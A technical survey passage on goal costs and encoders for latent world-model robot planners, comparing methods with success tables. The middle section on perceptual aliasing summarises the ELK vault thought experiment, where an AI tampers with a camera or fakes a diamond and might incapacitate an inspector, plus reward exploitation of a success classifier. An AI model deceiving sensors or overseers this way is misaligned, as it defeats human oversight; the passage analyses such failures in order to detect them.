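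A planner that replans has to find the marked point again in each new frame. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert and colleagues did this by training a registration network that estimates how every pixel has moved between two images. The network compares the current frame with the first frame and with a goal image in which the user has marked the same point. As the object moves towards the goal, it gets harder to match the current frame to the first frame and easier to match it to the goal image. The planner weights the two position estimates by how well the colours at the matched points agree.

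On pushes of 15 cm, every method succeeded in 83% of cases. On pushes of 30 cm, the planner succeeded in 20% of cases using the predictor's estimate of the object's position, 45% using a standard tracking program and 66% using registration. Knowing where the object is also lets the robot retry after losing it. Registration can fail when an object is too far from its position in the comparison image. It can also match the wrong object if the colours are the same, and the colour check does not detect the error. The whole method requires target objects to stay visible, so the robot could not put something in a box and close the lid.

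Latent planners have dropped both clicks and registration. Their predictors output features instead of pixel motion, so they don't predict how far a marked point will move. Chen and colleagues' tracker keeps part of the idea by following chosen objects through predicted video frames.

### Learning the goal from several examples

Some goals have no single correct image. If a fork should lie to the right of a plate, the plate can be anywhere, so scoring arrangements by their distance to one photograph penalizes most of the correct ones. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore has the user supply five images of success and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a new image also shows success.

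Five images are far too few to train a classifier from scratch, so Xie and colleagues first trained a network on 122 arrangement tasks, with about 25 images of success and 45 of failure for each. This training lets the network adapt to a new task with one step of gradient descent on the five new images. The arm's pose was random in all the training images, so the network learned to ignore it. During planning, the classifier scores the predicted frames.

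On 20 arrangement tasks with a real robot arm, this method succeeded substantially more often than planning with pixel distance or with distance in the features of an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images). About half of its failures on single tasks came from the planner or the predictor. The rest came from the classifier, which accepted a wrong final image or rejected a correct plan. Unfamiliar objects in the background were the most common cause of failure.

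An optimizer can exploit such a classifier. In a simulated task, Xie and colleagues used CEM to train a policy that shapes a rope, with the classifier's output as the reward. When the rope ended up in the wrong shape, the policy had usually still received a high reward. Even so, training with the classifier gave a lower median error (0.27) than training with pixel distance (0.54) or autoencoder distance (0.59). Training on the true rope shape gave 0.16.

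To limit this, the method gives no reward below a confidence threshold. This removes doubtful successes but not confident mistakes. It also gives all plans below the threshold the same score, so CEM can't favor the ones that are nearly correct. Xie and colleagues suggest collecting the images that the classifier mistakes for successes and retraining it with them as examples of failure.

### Goals in current latent planners

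Most current planners again use a single goal image. *RoboJEPA* has no counterpart to the robot-aware mask, so its distance includes the features that show the arm. The optional position term in JEPA-WM's objective resembles the robot term of Hu and colleagues, but it adds to the arm's influence instead of removing the arm from the image comparison. Whether latent distance is less sensitive to the arm than pixel distance depends on the encoder.

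Some recent work keeps the latent planner but specifies the goal without a photograph. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) trains a small network that turns a target pose, such as the desired position of a cube, into a goal latent. The study usually specifies the goal with a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured by a depth sensor. Some versions of the network also received the current latent. In every setting, at least one of these versions had a success rate within one standard deviation of that achieved by planning towards an encoded goal cloud.

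On TwoRoom, Reacher and PushT, the target specifies everything that moves. The problem of the arm returns on Cube, where the target specifies the cube but not the arm, and the goal latent must still contain some arm pose. When the network was not given the current latent, success on Cube fell by up to 10 percentage points.

A sentence is easier to supply than a pose, but so far it works less well. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), a small network turns a sentence into a goal latent. On navigation tasks, the planner had a success rate of 0.84 with a sentence and 1.00 with a goal image. On pushing tasks, its success rate with a sentence was only about a fifth of its rate with a goal image.

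### When different states look the same

Perceptual aliasing, where different states produce the same image, remains even if the cost ignores everything irrelevant. Let $I(s)$ be the camera image of state $s$. If $I(s_1) = I(s_2)$, then $E(I(s_1)) = E(I(s_2))$ for every encoder $E$ that sees only this image, so no distance between encodings can separate the two states. A cube on the table and a cube held slightly above it can look nearly identical from overhead.

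*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes three causes of such confusion, and they need different remedies. If the observation lacks the information, the robot needs another view or sensor. If the image contains it but the encoder discards it, a better encoder can help. If only earlier frames contained it, as when an object has gone into a box, the model needs memory.

The last row of the table above is an example of the first cause. When the arm covers both the cube and the target spot, the masked cost is zero, as it would be if the cube were on its target. Hu and colleagues recognized that their cost could reward hiding the object, but did not find this a problem in practice, because their search found the true solution, which had a lower cost. Its cost is lower only if the target spot stays visible, since the missing cube then adds 50 to the cost of hiding it.

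A second camera makes it much harder to match the goal image without reaching the goal. Adding one raised the robot-aware system's success on simulated pick-and-place from 8 to 14 of 20 trials. Part of the gain may come from better prediction, since Hu and colleagues retrained the predictor on both views. With the pixel cost, success stayed at 0 of 20 for both predictors, so a second view does not fix a cost that measures the wrong thing. Some goals require a second view. Ebert and colleagues used two cameras to specify lifting an object to a point in space, because one image leaves the object's position along the line of sight ambiguous.

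Let $M_j$ be the set of states in which sensor $j$ gives the same reading as in the goal state. With $k$ sensors in the cost function, the planner accepts any state in $M_1 \cap \dots \cap M_k$. Adding a sensor can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and the problem is solved only if every remaining state meets the goal. A scale under the box would distinguish a full box from an empty one, but not the right contents from others of equal weight.

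*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents an extreme version of this in a thought experiment. An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action sequence, and the system searches for a sequence whose forecast people would approve. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The forecast is correct because the camera will show what looks like a diamond, so predicted and achieved cost are both low even though the real diamond is gone.

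The state $s$ includes the camera, so a plan can produce a matching image by changing the camera instead of the scene. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but do not consider them a solution, because a sufficiently capable planner might find a plan that deceives all of them, and it is unstable to need ever more sensors to guard against one's own system. They treat a human inspector as another sensor, since in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself. Their argument concerns what is possible for very capable systems, whereas a tabletop planner that searches over 25 small arm movements has far fewer ways to deceive a camera, though hiding a cube behind the gripper is one of them.

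Christiano and colleagues prefer to train a second output of the predictor to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Their main worry is that this output could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage instead of what the predictor's internal features imply about the diamond. Both give the same answers on training cases that people judge correctly. The same concern applies to a probe trained on labels that people assigned from camera frames. Labels from a simulator's physical state, or from a sensor the camera cannot influence, avoid this problem for the cases they cover.

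The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different test, which checks whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason it does in training images without tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides four datasets for a similar problem, in which several measurements can all indicate success even though the outcome did not occur. These are text datasets for testing language models, so their results do not carry over directly to camera images, and the detection methods tried on them left considerable room for improvement.

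## Choosing the encoder

The planner uses only the information that the encoder keeps from the goal image. A good encoder gives clearly different latents to states that differ in ways that matter to the task, such as a cube on its target and a cube 5 cm away. Images that differ only in lighting should have nearly equal latents. Actions with different effects must also lead to different latents. If pushing a cube left and pushing it right lead to almost the same latent, the search has little basis for choosing between them.

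Preventing collapse does not ensure any of this. LeWorldModel guards against collapse with a training penalty called SIGReg, which projects each batch of latents onto random directions in latent space and is high when the projections do not follow a normal distribution. A collapsed encoder gets a high penalty because its projections onto each direction are all equal. But the penalty depends only on the set of latents, not on which image produced each one. Randomly shuffling the latents among the images would leave the penalty unchanged but destroy all information about the physical state.

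The prediction loss rules out a random shuffle, because no predictor could then forecast the next latent, but it still allows other bad solutions. Suppose the table's colour and texture differ in each recording. An encoder that records only the table's appearance produces latents that vary widely across the dataset, and a predictor that copies the current latent is always right. Both losses are low, but every plan gets the same predicted score.

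Zeng and colleagues measured how often LeWorldModel fails each requirement. Its latent distance was little better than guessing at telling near frames from far ones on Cube, and did slightly worse than that on TwoRoom and Reacher, with error rates of nearly 48%. To test sensitivity to appearance, they took comparisons that the encoder got right and applied the same change of brightness, tint or pattern to all the images. On Cube, 19.6% of the comparisons then came out wrong. To get the error rate for action outcomes given earlier, they executed seven different action sequences from one state and checked whether the predicted outcomes lay farther apart where the real ones did.

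Even so, LeWorldModel solves about 82% of Reacher problems, so its latent distance is probably more reliable in the comparisons that decide a search.

### Encoders that learn by reconstructing images

Some early latent planners used the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). *Hierarchical Foresight* (Nair and Finn, 2019) compared distance in an eight-dimensional VAE latent space with pixel distance, on a maze task in which a small block had to pass through gaps in walls. Once the block and its goal position no longer overlap, pixel distance hardly depends on how far apart they are. Latent distance might have provided a smoother signal.

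The planner solved fewer problems with the VAE latent than with pixel distance at every difficulty: 62% against 93% of the easy ones, 49% against 68% of the medium ones, and 23% against 33% of the hard ones. Nair and Finn found that the latent cost was close to zero whenever the block was reasonably near its goal, so CEM often got stuck just short of it. This fits the large gap on the easy problems, where the block starts in the same section as the goal and the last few steps matter most. The training loss is a likely cause, because moving a small block by a pixel or two changes few pixels, so encoding its exact position barely reduces the loss. Pixel distance also avoids its worst problem here, since the maze contains no robot arm.

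*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) trains a model to encode the current image together with the goal image and reconstruct the difference between them. Background that is the same in both images cancels out, so the latent can use its capacity for what still has to change. But an arm in the wrong pose is also part of the difference, so this does not by itself give the object more weight than the arm.

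### Frozen encoders and encoders trained with the predictor

Most current planners either freeze a general-purpose encoder, as DINO-WM does, or train the encoder together with the predictor, as LeWorldModel does. *LiND-JEPA* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same recordings, with three training runs per model and 50 problems per task. Near goals were 25 steps from the start, with 50 actions allowed, and distant goals were 100 steps away, with 200 allowed. The table gives success rates in percent.

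| Task | LeWorldModel, near | DINO-WM, near | LeWorldModel, distant | DINO-WM, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 95.3 | 78.7 | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| TwoRoom | 86.7 | 100.0 | 22.0 | 64.7 |
| Reacher | 80.0 | 71.3 | 73.3 | 96.0 |
| Cube | 68.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 64.7 |
| Average | 82.5 | 81.5 | 42.3 | 59.0 |

For near goals, the two encoders perform about equally on average, but the results vary a lot by task. The trained encoder is better on PushT, and the frozen one is better on TwoRoom and Cube. For distant goals, the frozen encoder is clearly better on every task except PushT, where both fail. We can't attribute all of this advantage to pretraining, because DINO-WM's latents are also far larger.

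The predictor influences an encoder that trains alongside it. In Shen and colleagues' own model, part of the latent must follow a linear rule,

$$\hat z^{\text{lin}}_{t+1} = \Big(K_0 + \sum_i a_{t,i} K_i\Big)\, z^{\text{lin}}_t ,$$

where the $K$ are learned matrices and $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th component of the action. The encoder therefore has to find features that respond to actions in this simple way. This needs no labels, and it raised success to 92.0% on near Cube goals and 94.0% on distant TwoRoom goals. When the linear rule ignored the action, near Cube success fell to 82.7%. On distant PushT goals the model solved only 11.3%, less than LeWorldModel.

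Problems that start out solved inflate Cube scores. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) drew 2,000 Cube problems by the usual method and found that the cube started within tolerance of its target in 745 of them. LeWorldModel solved 68.5% of all the problems but only 49.7% of those in which the cube had to move.

Hara and Suzuki also tested how precisely these encoders record the position of a robot's hand. They used Stack, a task in which the robot places one cube on another and the hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position. A linear probe on LeWorldModel's latents had a median error of 3.2 cm. For frozen encoders, the error was 3.1 cm with small DINOv2, 2.1 cm with large DINOv2 and 4.0 cm with V-JEPA 2. LeWorldModel still solved 45% of the problems in which only the hand had to move, so Hara and Suzuki's conclusion that such latents cannot separate successful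 plans from failures is too strong. A linear probe can miss information that the latent stores in a nonlinear form. Still, the test shows that neither pretraining nor a bigger encoder guarantees the precision a task requires.

### Inverse dynamics

The recordings used for training already contain actions, and an inverse-dynamics loss uses them to shape the encoder. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, dropped SIGReg and trained with only two terms:

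$$\mathcal L = \lVert P(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda \,\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h$ is the inverse-dynamics model. If the encoder collapsed, $h$ would receive the same input every time and could do no better than output the average action. Any lower error requires latents that carry information about what the agent did. The first term penalises information that the predictor can't forecast. Together, the two terms favour latents that encode what the agent controls and leave out random changes in the scene.

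A toy experiment shows this selection in images of two dots, one that the actions moved and one that moved at random. The encoder could use 64 numbers, but nearly all the variation in its latents lay along two directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. The random dot had almost no influence. Each action also produced a roughly constant shift in latent space, although no loss term enforced this. A constant shift is an easy way to make the action recoverable from two latents.

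On Cube, the method solved 84% of problems, compared with 59% for the same architecture with SIGReg. The two were about equal on TwoRoom, Reacher and PushT. Zeng and colleagues also trained the method and got almost the same result on Cube, 83.7%, but the released LeWorldModel reached 69.7% in their test. Against this stronger baseline, the gain shrinks from 25 points to 14. In the same comparison, the method did worse than LeWorldModel on Reacher, with 73.2% against 82.3%.

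Training with this loss tends to leave out information that the action does not reveal. On PushT, $h$ can often infer the action from the pusher alone, so the loss does little to make the encoder record how the block is turned. A linear probe for the block's angle reached an $R^2$ of 0.664, compared with 0.931 for SIGReg. A small nonlinear probe reached 0.882, compared with 0.987. PushT success did not drop noticeably, but it might on a task with a tighter limit on the angle. Ivashkov and colleagues list other limits. The method struggles when different actions cause the same visible change, as when an agent pushes against a wall in slightly different directions. Their encoder can't record velocity because a single frame does not show it. If the goal concerns something that the training actions did not affect, the encoder may have discarded it.

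One can also keep SIGReg and add the inverse-dynamics loss to it, as Wang and colleagues did when they raised LeWorldModel's success on PushT.

### Scenes in which little moves

The strongest case for inverse dynamics comes from a benchmark on which LeWorldModel fails. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* introduces SLIM, in which a small disc must travel to a coloured zone or push one of several small objects there. The same kind of model that solved 98% of PushT problems solved 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. A probe could not locate the disc from the model's latents, even though they had not collapsed to a single point. The probe's average error was 163 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide, about the same as always guessing the average position.

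The proposed explanation is that actions change too little of the image. Random actions alter 0.37% of the frame per predictor step on SLIM and 0.64% on PushT, where the large block moves whenever the disc touches it. If hardly anything moves, an encoder that leaves out all moving bodies barely increases the prediction loss. Setting SIGReg to a third or three times its usual weight did not help.

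The study tested this explanation by changing the simulator. When the radius of the objects was doubled, the share of the frame that changed stayed at 0.36%, and LeWorldModel still failed in all 400 trials. With lighter objects and a larger, faster disc, the share rose to 1.10% and then 1.65%, and the success rate rose to 10% and then 53%. So the size of the objects matters less than how much of the image the actions change.

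Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised success on the original SLIM from 0.3% to 34.8%, averaged over three training runs. The study applied the loss to pairs of encoded frames and to pairs made of an encoded frame and a prediction. Success was 29.8% when the loss was applied only to pairs of encoded frames, and 1.0% when it was applied only to pairs that included a prediction, where it could not change the encoder. Success was 0.2% when the actions were shuffled among the training examples, so the gain did not come from simply adding a network.

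Most of this gain is in navigation, though. The repaired model moved the disc to the right zone in 99% of trials. It solved 24% of medium pushing problems, but always moving in one well-chosen direction solves 20% of them. On hard pushes, where that strategy never works, the model solved 16%, and on the hardest it solved none.

Using a frozen DINOv2 encoder did not solve the problem. It reached 4.8% without the inverse-dynamics loss and 16.3% with it. The loss could train only a thin layer that reduced the encoder's output from 384 numbers to 192. This setup also differs from DINO-WM, which keeps the features of every patch.

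A developer can check for this failure before running any plan. Take a latent $z$, feed the predictor 32 random actions, and compare how much the predictions $\hat z^{(k)}$ differ from one another with how far they lie from $z$:

$$S = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(\operatorname{Var}_k[\hat z^{(k)}]\big)}{\operatorname{mean}\big(\lVert \hat z^{(k)} - z\rVert^2\big)} ,$$

with both terms averaged over many starting latents and taken per latent dimension. If the action makes no difference, $S$ is close to zero. LeWorldModel scored 0.00038 on SLIM and 0.67 on PushT, and the repaired model scored about 0.6 on SLIM. All of the study's 28 configurations with $S$ below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that value success ranged from 1% to 83%, so a good score only rules out this particular fault.

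### Training on the quantities that decide success

If the training data include physical measurements, a developer can train the encoder to record them. Hara and Suzuki use only the quantities that appear in the task's success rule. For each quantity $p_t$, such as the position of the hand, they add a linear map $W$ and train it on both the encoder's latent and the predictor's:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \operatorname{mean}_t \lVert W z_t - p_t\rVert^2 + \operatorname{mean}_t \lVert W \hat z_t - p_t\rVert^2 .$$

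The same $W$ has to work for both predicted and encoded latents because the planner compares them. $W$ is discarded after training, so the planner runs as before and needs no measurements. On Stack, this training reduced the probe error for the hand from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm.

Success rates changed much less. The next table gives the change in percentage points, with statistically significant changes in bold. In the Coffee task, a robot inserts a pod into a coffee machine. For PushT, "hand" means the pusher.

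| Task | Success without the loss | Hand only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 30.1% | −1.30 | −0.40 | **+5.05** |
| Coffee | 34.0% | 0.00 | **+3.90** | −0.60 |
| Cube | 68.5% | +0.25 | **+3.40** | **+3.25** |
| PushT | 91.5% | **+2.00** | +0.20 | **+3.50** |
| Stack, frozen small DINOv2 | 32.0% | **+7.10** | **−7.70** | **+4.20** |

The near-zero changes on Stack combine two opposite effects. With labels for the hand only, success rose by 5.9 points on problems where only the hand had to move and fell by 8.2 points on problems where the cube had to move too. With labels for the cube only, the pattern reversed. Labelling both avoided a significant loss in either group, and Hara and Suzuki recommend it as the default. The size of the gain is less certain because they trained most versions only once. Five versions for Stack with both labels, which differed in loss weights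 and random seed, improved success by 1.35 to 11.35 points.

A better probe result can go together with worse planning. The model with labels for the cube only recorded the hand more accurately than the original model, yet it reached fewer hand goals. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the probe error fell and so did the success rate. The scale of the features may be part of the reason. Suppose a latent contains the hand position $h$ and the object position $q$ multiplied by a factor $w$. The planner's cost is then

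$$\lVert \Delta h\rVert^2 + w^2 \lVert \Delta q\rVert^2 .$$

A linear probe recovers $q$ perfectly for any $w$ other than zero, because it can multiply by $1/w$. But if $w = 0.1$, the planner treats a 10 cm error in the object's position like a 1 cm error in the hand's. Training on one quantity could increase its share of the distance and reduce the share of another, even if the probe still recovers the other quantity well. Hara and Suzuki do not determine the cause.

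The labels must also describe something visible in the image. Reacher's recordings store joint angles without wrapping them at a full turn, so the same pose can have labels that differ by $2\pi$. Training on these angles lowered success by 1.7 points, which was not a significant change. Using the sine and cosine of each angle would remove the ambiguity.

### PhyLatent

PhyLatent, from Zeng and colleagues, combines physical labels with four other losses on top of LeWorldModel's own two.

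- The appearance loss shifts the brightness and colours of a frame at random and pulls its latent toward that of the original frame.
- The state loss trains a small network to read the physical state from both encoded and predicted latents, much like the loss of Hara and Suzuki.
- The alignment loss passes the predicted latent and the latent of the real next frame through the same small networks and makes the outputs agree. One of these networks also takes the action into account.
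- The separation loss gives the predictor a different action sequence from the same starting point and penalizes predictions that are too close together for how much the actions differ.
- The denoising loss adds random noise to the latent of the real next frame and trains a network to estimate that noise from the predicted latent and the action.

The separation loss assumes that different actions have different results, which is often false. For example, an arm that moves to the left or right of a cube without touching it leaves the cube in the same place. The loss would still push the two predictions apart, though they should differ somewhat because the arm's pose differs.

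Zeng and colleagues compared PhyLatent with several alternatives on 600 problems per task. These included LeWorldModel with only the state loss added, and Sub-JEPA, which needs no labels and applies the Gaussian penalty to random parts of the latent space instead of the whole. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | LeWorldModel | State loss only | PhyLatent | Inverse dynamics | Sub-JEPA |
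|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 69.67 | 80.67 | 81.67 | 83.67 | 76.83 |
| TwoRoom | 83.17 | 96.33 | 96.83 | 100.00 | 94.17 |
| Reacher | 82.33 | 67.17 | 82.17 | 73.17 | 84.83 |
| PushT | 84.50 | 82.83 | 85.50 | 85.83 | 89.50 |
| Average | 79.92 | 81.75 | 86.54 | 85.67 | 86.33 |

PhyLatent clearly outperforms LeWorldModel on Cube and TwoRoom and does about as well elsewhere. The gain is larger on harder versions of the same tasks. On TwoRoom goals 75 steps away, success rose from 16.0% to 46.7%, and on the quarter of Cube problems with the longest moves, it rose from 26.7% to 60.0%. But the averages for inverse dynamics and Sub-JEPA are within one point of PhyLatent's, and neither method needs physical labels. Only one trained model per task was tested for each method, so differences this small don't establish which is better.

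PhyLatent's main drawback is that it needs labels. For Cube, these are 28 numbers, including joint velocities and whether the gripper touches something. A simulator supplies these directly, but a real robot would need extra sensors or a tracking system for the cube. Zeng and colleagues also set the loss weights by hand for each task. The state loss alone accounts for most of the gain on Cube and TwoRoom, but it lowers success on Reacher by 15 points. That drop could come from the joint velocities in the Reacher labels, which a single frame doesn't show, or from the joint angles, which may have the same wrapping problem that Hara and Suzuki describe.

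The other losses somehow compensate for this, but removing one of them can reduce success. On Reacher, success fell from 82.2% to 33.5% without the alignment loss and to 63.2% without the appearance loss. But on TwoRoom, removing both the state and alignment losses left success at 98.0%, slightly above the full method.

PhyLatent lowered all three error rates on Cube, from 19.6% to 11.0% for changes of appearance, from 45.5% to 32.8% for near and far states, and from 14.5% to 7.7% for the effects of actions. However, these measures predict success poorly. On Reacher, the first two fell by 11 and 14 points, but success did not change. When Zeng and colleagues removed the alignment loss there, success collapsed even though the error rate for near and far states fell further, from 33.5% to 27.8%. On Cube, doubling all five loss weights improved every measure but left success about the same.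 One reason may be that the measures scale every latent to length one, while the planner uses unscaled latents.

A linear probe doesn't explain the Cube result any better. PhyLatent raised the probe's $R^2$ from 0.654 to 0.982 for the gripper's pose but only from 0.779 to 0.789 for the cube's pose, although success depends only on the cube. Hara and Suzuki found that training on the hand position didn't help on Cube, so a more precise encoding of the gripper probably didn't cause the 12-point gain.

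Robustness to appearance also depends on the task. When Zeng and colleagues laid a faint texture over both the current frame and the goal image, PhyLatent solved 78.0% of Cube problems and LeWorldModel solved 58.0%. On TwoRoom, the same texture reduced PhyLatent to 44.7% and LeWorldModel only to 77.3%. On Reacher, they solved 44.7% and 82.7% respectively. The appearance loss trains only on uniform shifts of brightness and colour, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to patterns. The tests also altered both images in the same way, so they don't cover cases where the goal image and the current frame differ in appearance, such as when the goal photo is taken in the morning and the robot works in the afternoon.

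### Testing an encoder before using it

The probe test needs frames with known physical states. For latents $z_i$ and measurements $p_i$, fit the linear map that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert W z_i - p_i\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W\rVert^2 ,$$

where the small constant $\alpha$ discourages extreme weights. Use separate recordings for fitting and testing, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and would make the probe look too accurate. Then compare the error with the task's tolerance in the same unit. An $R^2$ of 0.98 can sound excellent and still mean an error of several centimetres on a large table. Repeat the test on predicted latents.

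A large error is a good reason to add a training signal or change the encoder. A small error doesn't show how much the quantity affects the planner's distance, so choosing between two encoders with small errors requires planning trials.

| Encoder and the signal it needs | What it tends to drop | What to probe for | Measured effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE (images only) | Small displacements near the goal | Object position, on frames close to the goal | Maze: 62%, 49% and 23%, against 93%, 68% and 33% with pixel distance |
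| Frozen DINOv2 (no encoder training) | Exact positions | Hand and object position, against the task's tolerance | Against LeWorldModel: distant goals 59.0% to 42.3%, near PushT goals 78.7% to 95.3% |
| LeWorldModel (frames and actions) | Bodies that change little of the frame | Position of the agent and of each object | 98% on PushT, 0.3% on SLIM |
| Inverse-dynamics training (frames and actions) | Things that the action does not reveal, such as a block's angle | Sine and cosine of the angle, position of uncontrolled objects | SLIM from 0.3% to 34.8%, Cube from 69.7% to 83.7%, Reacher from 82.3% to 73.2% |
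| Training on success quantities (physical labels) | Performance on unlabelled parts of the task, which a probe may not reveal | Every quantity in the success rule, on predicted latents too | With all labels: +3.25 to +5.05 points on Stack, Cube and PushT, no gain on Coffee |
| PhyLatent (physical labels) | Reliability under new textures and backgrounds | Agent and object position, on frames with altered texture | Average from 79.9% to 86.5%, no gain on Reacher, TwoRoom with added texture 44.7% against 77.3% |

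## Choosing the distance to the goal

As the example with the factor $w$ showed, a linear probe can read a quantity accurately even if that quantity hardly affects the planner's distance. A trained latent has no such explicit factor, but we can use the probe to calculate how much of the distance comes from position.

### How position gets lost in the sum

Suppose a probe reads the agent's position from a latent as $p = Wz + b$, where $W$ has two rows, one per coordinate. Only changes within the plane spanned by those rows affect the output. The orthogonal projection onto this plane is

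$$P_W = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W .$$

Let $\delta = \hat z_H - z_g$ be the difference between the predicted final latent and the goal latent. Its part inside the plane is at right angles to the rest, so the squared distance splits without a cross term:

$$\lVert \delta\rVert^2 = \lVert P_W\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P_W)\delta\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the total cost is 100, and the agent's position contributes 0.6. A plan that brings the agent exactly to the goal position and changes nothing else lowers the cost to 99.4. Another plan leaves the agent where it is but lowers the rest of the cost by 1%, from 99.4 to 98.4. Its total is 99.0, so the planner selects it even though the agent gets no closer to the goal.

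These numbers are realistic. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined three LeWorldModel models trained on TwoRoom. A linear probe recovered position with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and a typical error of 1.8 pixels, but the position part made up only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance. They then planned with each part separately, on 40 problems with 50 actions allowed. Goals in the same room and goals across the wall came from the same range of straight-line distances.

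| Planning cost | Success |
|---|---|
| Full latent distance | 1.7% |
| Position part only | 90.8% |
| Remainder only | 1.7% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 94.2% |

Refitting the probes without the recordings that supplied the test problems did not overturn the result. More search did not help. For one of the models, success stayed at 2.5% when the search increased from 300 candidates over 10 rounds to 1,000 candidates over 20 rounds.

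The 1.7% baseline comes from this distance-controlled test. In Li and colleagues' main test, which has 100 problems with longer routes, planning with the full latent distance solved 7.0% on average (16%, 5% and 0% for the three models). Other studies report success rates of over 80% on TwoRoom, far above both figures, because their goals are only 25 steps away.

LeWorldModel's training probably explains much of the small share. Its regularizer, SIGReg, prevents collapse by pushing the latents towards equal spread in every direction. With equal spread across 192 directions, any two of them supply $2/192$, or about 1%, of the average squared distance. SIGReg can therefore also reduce how much the quantity that the planner needs contributes to the distance.

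You and colleagues point out that a TwoRoom image depends only on the agent's position, so the remainder must also depend on position, apart from prediction error, and is not just noise. But the dependence is curved. Latents seem to be arranged like points on a coiled rope, where two points on neighbouring turns are close through the air but far apart along the rope. When You and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the latents, methods that rely only on each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, while methods that preserve straight-line distances folded the rooms onto themselves.

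Better prediction does not cure this. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that two equally exact models can rank the same two goals in opposite orders. Take an exact model with encoder $E$ and predictor $P$, and any invertible matrix $A$. The model with

$$E'(o) = A\,E(o), \qquad P'(z,a) = A\,P(A^{-1}z,\,a)$$

is also exact. If the differences to two goals are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the first goal is nearer. If $A$ multiplies the first coordinate by ten, they become $(10,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and now the second goal is nearer. SIGReg discourages this particular stretching, but neither it nor the prediction loss rewards a latent distance that agrees with the number of steps to the goal.

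### Where the distance stops rising

The flattening that Singh found in a reproduction of LeWorldModel shows in these averages over 7,140 pairs of TwoRoom positions.

| Real distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Most of the rise happens within the first 40 units. The later decline is slight, but it can lead a planner away from a distant goal.

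Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, give a general reason for the flattening. They write the average squared distance between a frame and another $k$ steps later as a sum of means and variances minus twice a covariance. In the simple case where each of $n$ features has mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho_k$ across those $k$ steps, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t - z_{t+k}\rVert^2 = 2n(1-\rho_k).$$

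As the frames get farther apart, $\rho_k$ approaches zero and the distance approaches its value for two unrelated frames. For 192 features, the unsquared distance between unrelated frames is $\sqrt{384} \approx 19.6$, close to the plateau in Singh's table. Once two frames are nearly unrelated, another step towards the goal barely changes the distance. The formula does not explain the final decline, which fits the coiled rope better.

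The agent's behaviour matches the table. For goals 100 steps away, the planner solved every problem that began less than 60 units from the goal, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started. The predictor was not the main problem, since the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

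Singh found nearly the same flattening and decline when testing the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. Across four checkpoints, success on distant goals rose with the correlation between latent and real distance, from 14% at a correlation of 0.42 to 80% at 0.87. The reported errors only partly support Singh's further claim that success fell as prediction accuracy rose. The least accurate predictor planned best, but the released model predicted less accurately than Singh's main checkpoint and also planned worse. The cause of the differences in success remains unclear because each checkpoint had only one training run and several settings changed at once.

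### Learning a cost from time

Any recording shows how many steps lie between two frames. A temporal-distance head is a small network that learns to estimate this number from two latents. The encoder and predictor stay frozen. Li and colleagues train theirs as follows:

1. Pick a recording, then a gap $\Delta$ of anything from one step to the length of the recording.
2. Take two frames $\Delta$ steps apart and encode them as $z_i$ and $z_j$.
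3. Feed the network $z_i$, $z_j$, their difference and the size of that difference, in random order of the two frames.
4. Adjust the network so that its output $m(z_i, z_j)$ approaches $\Delta$.
5. During planning, score each candidate by $m(\hat z_H, z_g)$ instead of $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g\rVert^2$.

On the main test, this raised success from 7.0% to 96.7% for LeWorldModel and from 32.7% to 84.0% for PLDM. Success fell to zero when the time gaps were shuffled among the training pairs, so the gain comes from the labels, not the extra network. Reweighting each feature separately was not enough. Even with weights fitted to true path lengths, success was only 21.3%, which makes sense if position is encoded in combinations of many features.

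Singh trained a similar head and changed nothing else in the planner. Success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26% to 98%. Using the distance between decoded positions instead gave 88% success, although that distance tracks real distance much more closely than the head's output does (a correlation of 0.99 against 0.82).

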